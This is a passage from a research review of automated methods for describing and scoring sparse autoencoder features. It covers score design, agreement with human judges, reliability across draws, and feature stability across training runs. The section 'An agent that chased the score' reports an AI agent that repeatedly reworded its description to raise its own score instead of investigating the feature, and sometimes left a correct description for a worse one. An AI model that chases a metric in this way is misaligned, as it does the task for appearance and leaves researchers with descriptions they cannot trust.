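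The measures can disagree. Puri and colleagues found a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" and has the description "belt". Its purity and responsiveness were high because the word appeared in the natural passages where the feature fired strongly. But its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts mostly produces text that does not activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer that its developers had fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score did only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning, which had improved the descriptions for simulation without targeting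 the other tests.

Larger dictionaries look easier to interpret on some scores and harder on others. Paulo and colleagues found that going from 16,000 to 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. When Puri and colleagues went from 16,000 to 65,000 features on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. The models and explainers were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But features in a larger dictionary tend to be more specific, and a vague description of a specific feature can still score well on detection, while clarity depends on getting the details right.

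Some researchers skip prediction and ask a language model for a rating. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, showed GPT-4o the top-activating passages for each feature and had it describe the feature in one sentence, identify what kind of thing triggers it, and score it from 1 to 5. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, a 4 allows one or two exceptions, a 3 allows "quite a few", a 2 means a broad theme without structure, and a 1 means no pattern. An SAE's score is the average over 100 features. Their new SAE scored 4.44, and the next best scored 4.25.

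This method cannot show that a description is wrong. GPT-4o gets no passages where the feature does not fire and makes no predictions about new passages, so the rating measures how similar GPT-4o judges the strongest examples to be. The "stop" feature would presumably get a 5. The averages also leave out many features, because Zeng and colleagues sampled only from those that fired above a set strength in at least four passages.

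### Which scores favour broad descriptions?

A description can be too broad or too narrow, and some measures detect only one of these faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron correctly described as "pet", which fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
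|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on all pictures of pets and no others, overlap scores "pet" above both "animal" and "dog", whereas recall can't separate "pet" from "animal" and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog". Overlap is the number of pictures that match the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. If people or models see only top-activating examples when they judge whether a description fits, their answers measure only recall, which favours broad descriptions.

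Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels. In one test they removed half of the labels at random to mimic a description that is too narrow, and in the other they added labels to mimic one that is too broad. A sound measure should fall in both tests. Only five passed, including correlation, overlap, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is what purity estimates. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, as most simulation studies do.

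The same description of the same feature can score very differently depending on the negatives, the passages on which the feature does not fire. For the "stop" feature, the description "the word stop" scores close to 1 in detection with random negatives, because the scorer accepts every passage containing "don't stop" and rejects nearly all the negatives, few of which contain "stop". If every negative contains "stop" after some other word, the scorer accepts them all and the score drops to 0.5, no better than guessing. An equal mixture of the two kinds of negatives gives 0.75.

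The broad description also passes fuzzing easily, because the wrongly marked tokens are usually random words and the scorer only has to notice that they aren't "stop". Purity depends on the sample, as detection does. If we treat each of the original 100 tokens as a passage, "the word stop" has a purity of 0.52, but its purity is 1 if the sample leaves out the two occurrences that don't activate the feature.

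A narrow description, by contrast, loses points on most of these tests because the sample always includes the activating passages it fails to cover, so standard practice favours broad descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's high-scoring descriptions and reported discouraging results. It treated each description as a claim about all and only the inputs that activate the neuron.

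Researchers can find harder negatives by taking passages on which features with similar directions fire but the feature under test does not. Paulo and colleagues recommend this but mostly used random negatives. They note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random passage is unlikely even to contain the right token in the wrong context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random passages and up to 50 from similar features. In that paper, two language models each write descriptions and test only the other's.

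### When chance is not 0.5

Descriptions unrelated to the feature should score at chance, and in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues they did. Random descriptions had a median score of 0.51 on detection, fuzzing and embedding, and −0.02 on simulation. But a scorer could beat chance without using the description if researchers build the test in a way that gives away the answers.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a giveaway in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the middle token had the strongest activation, so the correct marks almost always included that token and the wrong marks almost never did. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language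 models given the descriptions. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. In the few passages where the rule gives the wrong answer, Chen found no sign that the language models were using the shortcut. Even so, a score of 0.84 on such a test is weak evidence that a description is good, because a scorer could do better by ignoring the description.

Chen recommends publishing each autointerpretation score alongside the best score that a rule can reach without using the description. A second check is to shuffle the descriptions among features and repeat the test. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial scorer reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions on those passages. Chen also found that EleutherAI's current software reuses some passages. All 50 activating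 passages in each test were supposed to be new to the explainer, but it had already seen 10 of them.

### How the examples change the description

The passages shown to the explainer affect the description as much as the scorer's passages affect the score. Bills and colleagues gave the explainer top-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling at random from all passages on which the feature fires, and with sampling equal numbers from each tenth of its activation range. The table gives median scores.

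| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences in the medians are small, and embedding scoring reverses the order. Descriptions from top-activating passages were better at rejecting passages where the feature does not activate, but they missed more of its weak activations. A test on top-activating passages alone would not have shown those misses. The test passages came equally from each tenth of the activation range, which favored descriptions based on a similar spread.

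The choice of examples can matter much more for individual features. One feature seemed, from its strongest examples, to represent a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description that covered all of these scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74. For a feature about food, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a clear description of meals and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Given a broader sample, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

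Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether "Buffy" is part of the buffer feature's meaning or noise that happens to share some letters. A researcher who thinks only strong activations matter will prefer the narrow description even though it scores lower.

Showing the explainer more passages raised the median fuzzing score slightly, from 0.73 with 10 passages to 0.76 with 40, but the score fell to 0.75 with 60. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains features without using passages. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. A researcher still needs passages to test the description with any of the prediction scores.

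### Testing a hypothesis before writing it down

An explainer that works from a fixed set of passages can't test its description on new ones. If all 40 of its passages contain "don't stop", it can't find out whether "please stop" would also activate the feature. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers partly addressed this problem by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having GPT-4 revise its description, which raised the scores.

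Agents can repeat this process in a loop. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V studies units in image networks. It can look up the images that most activate a unit, generate new images, edit existing ones, and use the results of each experiment to plan the next. An agent with similar tools for text could test the "stop" feature on "please stop", "won't stop" and "don't go" to see which part of the phrase matters. For artificial neurons with known correct descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an older method that writes its description in a single step.

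The extra experiments cost more, so EleutherAI suggests running cheaper methods on every feature and using agents only where those methods disagree. Agents improve only the description. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that a language model still makes the final judgement, and its errors can go unnoticed. Their system collects descriptions from three explainers, scores each one with three tests, and directs a human expert to the features that most need checking. The expert then decides whether a failure comes from the feature, which may respond to unrelated things, or from the explainers, which may have overlooked a shared word ending or topic. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the models as a sign that a description is reliable, but they acknowledge that explainers can also agree because they share the same biases.

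## Do language-model judges agree with people?

If explainers and scorers share biases, they can agree on a description that a person would reject. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people do the judge's task, or a similar one, and comparing the results. Agreement varies a lot with what people are asked. For example, a language model can agree with people about which features are clear but disagree about which of two descriptions of a feature is better.

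### Early checks on descriptions

In OpenAI's 2023 study, GPT-4 both wrote and tested the descriptions, so the results needed a human check. Bills and colleagues had contractors do both tasks as well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. But OpenAI reported that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht also note that larger models were better at scoring descriptions, though none, including GPT-4, matched people.

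Paulo and colleagues compared several automated scores with people's ratings. People read a passage and a feature's description, then chose one of four ratings: unrelated to the text, vaguely related, present but incomplete, or an accurate description of the activating tokens. They rated 700 passages for 81 descriptions, with at least five passages per description, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each description. The rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

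With 81 descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from 0.43 to 0.73 for simulation, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between fuzzing and embedding is much too large to be due to chance. Fuzzing may have come first partly because it resembles the human rating task, in which the highest rating was for a description that fits the activating tokens.

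Each description in this experiment belonged to a different feature, and a clear feature tends to get a good description, which both people and models will rate highly. A score could therefore correlate well with people's ratings just by separating clear features from unclear ones. This experiment doesn't show whether the score would pick the better of two descriptions of the same feature.

### The same puzzle for people and models

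Paulo and Belrose gave people and models the same intruder test, without feature descriptions. They took 56 features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each puzzle had five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. The researchers highlighted the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so that a lack of highlighting would not identify it. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

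The researchers solved the puzzles themselves, usually 10 to 20 for each feature. They shuffled the features so that they would rarely see the same one several times in a row, which could have taught them its meaning. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

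Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved 50 puzzles for each feature, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The researchers also compared several models using 100 puzzles per feature. The table gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

| | Person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | QwQ 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | | | |
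| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, so it could barely do the task. The other four models' scores correlate more strongly with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with people's scores (0.77 to 0.84). These models may share tendencies that people don't have, but the human scores are also noisier. If a judge's true success rate on a feature is 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points with 15 puzzles and 5 points with 100. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across features, the extra noise would lower the correlations with people by a little under a tenth, which is about the size of the gap.

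With a sample of 56 features, the plausible range around 0.85 runs from about 0.75 to 0.91. Agreement is therefore strong on this task, but the sample is too small to rank the four larger models reliably. We also don't know whether the result holds for larger language models, whose features may be more abstract.

There is less evidence on agreement between people. Two people solved three to five puzzles for each of 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87. With four puzzles, the standard error of a feature's score is about 24 points. Errors that large would normally have pulled the correlation well below 0.87 if the two people had solved different puzzles, so they probably solved the same ones, and easy or hard puzzles moved both scores together. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Both estimates are uncertain, and the lower one is compatible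 with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.82.

Despite the high correlation, people did better than Claude on most features. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that models are not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. But it also means a cutoff based on a model's score would reject some features that a person understands.

Human scores on the intruder test had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's scores on the same test, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Unlike the intruder test, fuzzing and detection also depend on how good the description is. Another method needs less compute and no description. It uses a small model to measure how similar a feature's activating passages are, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it gives too little weight to the activating tokens relative to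 the surrounding text.

### How a 97% match can give a correlation of 0.74

The three people in the *C2R* user study wrote their own description of each of the 30 features, then used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. They matched the judge, GPT-5-mini, on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74.

The match rate counts individual predictions, while the correlation depends on whether people and the model found the same features easier to predict. Most features in this study were easy to predict. The average score was about 0.92 for both SAE designs, which left little variation to correlate.

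A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A 97.3% match means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. Suppose they fall on 12 different features. Each disagreement then moves one feature's score by 1/15, or 6.7 points. If the human scores $x$ and the model scores $y$ have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }(x-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{average of }(x-y)^2 = \frac{12}{30}\times\left(\frac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.0018$$

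The correlation is 0.74 when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.059. The same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.98 if the standard deviation were 0.20. Both published figures can therefore be right, but readers need to know the spread of the scores to interpret them.

Participants who agreed with GPT-5-mini more often did not always have a higher correlation. One matched it on 97.8% of predictions and had a correlation of 0.74, while another matched it on 97.6% and had a correlation of 0.86. The third matched it on 96.7% and had a correlation of 0.63.

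GPT-5-mini looks adequate for comparing the average scores of whole SAEs. When the researchers repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5, no SAE's average changed by as much as 0.01, and the five designs stayed in the same order. The judge would be riskier to use for deciding which of two fairly clear features is clearer, because one different answer out of 15 could reverse the result.

### Which description is better?

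*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a small test of whether a language-model judge agrees with a person about the quality of descriptions. The person saw 100 pairs of descriptions written by a model, each next to the description it was supposed to match, and judged which one in each pair was better. The language-model judge had scored the same descriptions. Their judgments matched exactly in 64 pairs and were opposite in only 3. In most of the rest, one judged the pair a tie and the other did not. Giving partial credit for near-agreement raises the agreement rate from 64% to 81.25%.

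The rate of direct conflict is reassuringly low, but some of the 64% agreement would be expected by chance. If the three possible answers, counting a tie, were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.46. The test also measured how closely a description matched a reference text, so if the reference was wrong about the feature, the person and the judge could agree on the wrong answer.

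In 2026, as part of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne started with descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing features and scoring the descriptions. They compared these descriptions with the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activations, account for edge cases and weak activations, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and fit into one or two short sentences.

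By these standards, 19 of the 50 descriptions failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates the feature when its effect on the output seemed to explain it better.
- Two were factually wrong. For example, Delphi described a feature as responding to "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, where the researchers needed 14 words to describe time information in formal event announcements.

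With 50 features, the true failure rate could be from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends heavily on the criteria. Only two descriptions were plainly false, and Delphi could not meet the requirement about outputs because it doesn't use a feature's effects on outputs.

### Experts who scored worse than the software

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses, and asked interpretability researchers to write descriptions too. The researchers could test prompts and steer the model, and wrote their descriptions to meet the five criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and scored all three sets. The table gives average scores on 27 features.

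| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts in the SPAR study had the best overall score on only one feature. In 2023, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and in 2024 EleutherAI found that models' descriptions were similar to a person's. But the 2024 comparison used one researcher's descriptions of 35 features, and EleutherAI warned that people do not always write with the fuzzing and detection tests in mind, so a description that people find good might need a different test. The SPAR experts wrote for a different purpose from the one the scorer measured.

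Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest two explanations. The experts' descriptions may be more accurate but harder for a language model to apply, because they include qualifications that cover weak and untidy activations. Or the features may limit the scores, because many have no single meaning that a sentence can capture.

The "so far" feature is good evidence for the first explanation. Delphi described it as the phrase "so far", and that description scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that it fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and that description scored 59%. Every passage containing "so far" fits both descriptions, and few random passages contain "thus far" or "to date", so the score should hardly have dropped even if the expert was wrong about the two extra phrases. The scorer must have misapplied the longer description, because the short one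 scored almost perfectly on the same feature.

The wording of the descriptions may have contributed. In Paulo and colleagues' published version of the detection test, the instructions prepare the scorer for a description that names a property of text, such as "male pronouns". Delphi's description has that form, while the expert's states what a feature activates on. The scorer may also work better with text written by the same model. Having Claude Haiku rewrite the experts' descriptions in Delphi's style, without changing their content, could test both possibilities.

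An expert described another feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. This description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the text that activates the feature scored 85.5%. To use the expert's description, the scorer has to work out what the model under study is about to predict, which is much harder than recognising a topic. EleutherAI pointed out this problem in 2024, using the example of a feature that promotes gendered pronouns, and concluded that such descriptions should be tested against the feature's effects.

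An expert described a third feature as being about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The description held up when the researchers tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, where chance is 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the scorer tended to give the opposite of the right answer, which vagueness in the feature would not explain.

The embedding scores seem to support the same explanation, but only weakly. Embedding doesn't require a language model to apply a description, and the experts were less than two points behind on it. However, embedding had the weakest relation to people's ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, and a test that separates good descriptions from bad ones poorly would give all three sets similar scores anyway.

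The evidence for a ceiling comes mainly from comparing features. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped features by how much of their total activation came from their most common token. The best of the three descriptions averaged 91.6% across the tests for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. Some features seem harder to describe by any of these methods.

But a ceiling can't explain why the experts did so much worse than the software on the same features. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that all three methods converge near the ceiling on difficult features, but on average the experts were still about 17 points behind the best description on the most diffuse features, compared with about 22 points on the most concentrated.

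The software could also have done better. A simple script that tried several ways of describing each feature and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of this gain may be luck, because picking the best of several attempts favours descriptions that happened to score well. Agents in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, which refine their descriptions through repeated experiments, predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. Descriptions written in one attempt therefore understate how well these features can be described.

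Nobody has yet established how much better the experts' descriptions are. The main evidence for their quality is that they meet criteria set by the same research team. A more direct test would ask people who have seen neither the feature nor the competing description to predict, from one description, which passages activate the feature. If people predicted better with the experts' descriptions, the scorer would be at fault, but if they also struggled with them, the qualifications would be making the descriptions worse for people too.

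### An agent that chased the score

To find what Delphi missed, the agent could generate texts that should or should not activate a feature, look for counterexamples, and steer the model to see how its output changed. This sometimes worked. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. The researchers also found that the agent's descriptions were generally shorter and easier to read than Delphi's.

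But the agent could also check its score as it worked, and it often tried to raise the score instead. On the feature about nonstandard grammatical words, it ran five rounds of experiments to test four theories. It then rephrased its description 45 times to try to improve its score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. In several runs, it found a correct description, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. About 15% of the features seemed to need a description of their output, but the agent rarely used steering because what it learned from steering didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's.

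## Does the same feature get the same score twice?

An agent that rewrites a description 45 times to gain 2% wastes its effort if repeating the test would change the score by more than that. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich published a study in which they scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the process at a time. They found that many scores were very unstable.

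### Four scores and four choices

The researchers took features from an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and from one for Apertus-8B, a larger Swiss model. They scored them with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, always using Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer. Passages were 32 tokens long, and the explainer usually saw the ten that activated the feature most. They varied four choices:

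- Text collection: the Pile (a broad mix of text that also served as the SAEs' training data), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- Random draw: five separate draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- Wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

The table gives the ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

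| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall. Its intraclass correlations (ICCs) across explainers were 0.75 and 0.85, which means that descriptions from two explainers did about equally well on the same passages. But the activating passages stayed the same when the explainer or the wording changed, so a feature with ten easy passages could score well every time. With new passages, the ICC for detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07.

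For one Pythia feature, all five draws of passages led to almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 depending on the draw. Gemini Flash described another feature as bacterial species when given passages from the Pile and as computer viruses when given code, yet the simulation scores were similar, at 0.87 and 0.79. Researchers therefore can't tell whether scores are stable from whether the descriptions agree.

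Unstable scores are a serious problem for anyone who uses them to pick features. Two random lists of ten from the 239 features in the Pythia test would share about 0.4 features on average. Based on the published overlaps, the top-ten lists from two draws shared roughly 0.3 features for simulation, 0.7 for purity, 0.9 for detection and 2.3 for fuzzing. When only the wording changed, the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine.

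### What an ICC near zero means

If the ICC is near zero, a feature's score on one draw barely predicts whether it will score higher than other features on the next. The features may still have clear meanings, and some may be much clearer than others.

The average over a whole SAE can also stay steady, as it did here for detection and fuzzing. Across the five draws on Pythia, average detection stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. But average purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.62, and average simulation changed even more:

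| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Independent random draws should not produce this pattern. With so many features, the averages should differ by only a few hundredths, and the averages for two unrelated models should not rise and fall together. Something about each draw must have affected all the features at once. For example, the software may have picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages.

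These shifts help to explain the negative ICCs, which van der Ben and colleagues interpret as rankings less consistent than chance. For random draws, they used a version of the ICC called one-way. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version "invalid and misleading" when there are systematic differences between conditions. Suppose that $V$ is the average variance of the scores within a draw, $c$ is the part of it that comes from stable differences between features, $S$ is the variance of the averages of the draws, and $k$ is the number of draws. Then, approximately,

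$$\text{ICC}_{\text{one-way}} \approx \frac{c - S/k}{V + (k-1)S/k}$$

A large $S$ can make the ICC negative even when $c$ is positive. For simulation on Pythia, the published figures give $V \approx 0.072$ and $S \approx 0.057$, so an ICC of −0.021 implies $c \approx 0.009$. Without the shifts, the ICC would be $c/V$, which is about 0.12 for Pythia and about 0.04 for Apertus. Both values are very poor, but neither is worse than chance.

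The ICC also depends on how much the features differ from each other. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* explains that, for brain scans, researchers can raise the ICC either by measuring more precisely or by choosing people who differ more. For example, if the error variance stays at 0.01 and the variance between features falls from 0.03 to 0.0025, the ICC falls from 0.75 to 0.20, even though the test is just as precise.

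This probably lowered the results for detection. Within each draw, the features' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Each feature had at most ten activating passages and ten others, so one different answer usually moved its score by 0.05, about one standard deviation. The more basic problem with fuzzing was that the scorer could barely do the task. Its average was mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with much larger tests, so fuzzing may be more reliable in other set-ups.

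The simulation test was also unusual in using one predicted number per passage, whereas the standard method predicts one for every token. If the correlation was computed from 20 passages, its standard error is about 0.23 when the predictions are unrelated to the activations. The standard deviation between features was 0.21 to 0.35, so much of the apparent variation could be sampling error.

Larger tests should help. If errors in different draws are independent and a single draw has reliability $r$, the average of $m$ draws has reliability

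$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Ten draws would use about as many activating passages as Paulo and colleagues used for each feature. That would raise the detection ICC from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. Reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 39 on Apertus. Small tests therefore explain much of the instability, but even a test with 100 activating passages may not rank features well.

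The low ICCs across text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to legal language may really be clearer in one collection than in another. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The study was also limited to one scorer and one layer of each model, each condition covered only 100 to 267 features, and about half of the Apertus features had fewer than ten activating passages.

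### Can the scores compare SAE designs?

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs for each model and concluded that choices in the scoring process matter more than the design. For simulation scores on Pythia, they attribute 50% of the variance to the random draw, 38% to the text collection, 5% to the explainer, 4% to the wording and 2% to the design. The design's share was at most 3% for every score on both models, except for detection on Apertus, where it was 15%.

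These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the shares for the scoring choices include changes in individual features. For example, wording accounts for 57% of the variance in fuzzing on Apertus, even though the averages for the four wordings differ by only 0.014. The design's share includes only differences in averages, because the researchers could not match features across designs. Comparing averages throughout is fairer, so this table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average on Pythia.

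| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Text collection | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wording | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SAE design | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By this measure, the design affects the score about as much as the text collection does, and more than the explainer does. A researcher who scores two designs on the same passages with the same models may therefore detect a real difference. Comparing scores from different papers is much riskier, because different passages alone can change the score more than a different design does.

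Which design scored better also depended on the measure. On Pythia, a standard SAE beat a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, by 0.76 to 0.60 on simulation, but the Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on detection. On Apertus, average detection ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 across designs. But with Gemini Flash's original descriptions, one of these SAEs averaged 0.62 in the test of explainers and 0.70 in the test of wordings, so a gap that large can appear without any change in design.

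### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring under several conditions before interpreting a difference between SAEs. Random draws are the cheapest condition to vary. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between lists of top features is at least twice what chance would give. To make results comparable, they also ask papers to report:

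- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of random draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability.

The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists can reach twice the chance level while sharing less than one feature on average, so the check depends mostly on the ICC. The checklist also leaves out the scorer, which the study did not vary, and the choice of non-activating passages. Other research shows that both can change the result.

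### Will a second SAE find the same features?

A score applies to a feature in one trained SAE, and a second training run may not produce that feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

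The researchers paired the features one to one to give the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this rule, the SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

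Features that appeared in more SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but some that did not recur also scored well. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and was described as responding to characters embedded in longer words. A feature that people can understand may therefore not appear in another SAE.

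Overlap depends on the SAE and on the measure. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. SAEs that penalise activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs and argued that researchers should prioritise consistency. Their figure is an average correlation between matched features, so it can be high even if a large minority of features have no close match.

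In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the small language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but few features were near that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. Stable features also had higher detection scores.

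The unstable features' individual directions changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the model's internal space each time, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can draw grids at different angles on a map and still describe the same places, though the grid lines aren't part of the landscape. If an SAE divides up a region in this way, a description of a single feature may be accurate for that SAE without identifying a unit that the model itself uses.

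Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that representations are built from a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These results fit the seed studies if common features are much more likely to recur than rare ones.

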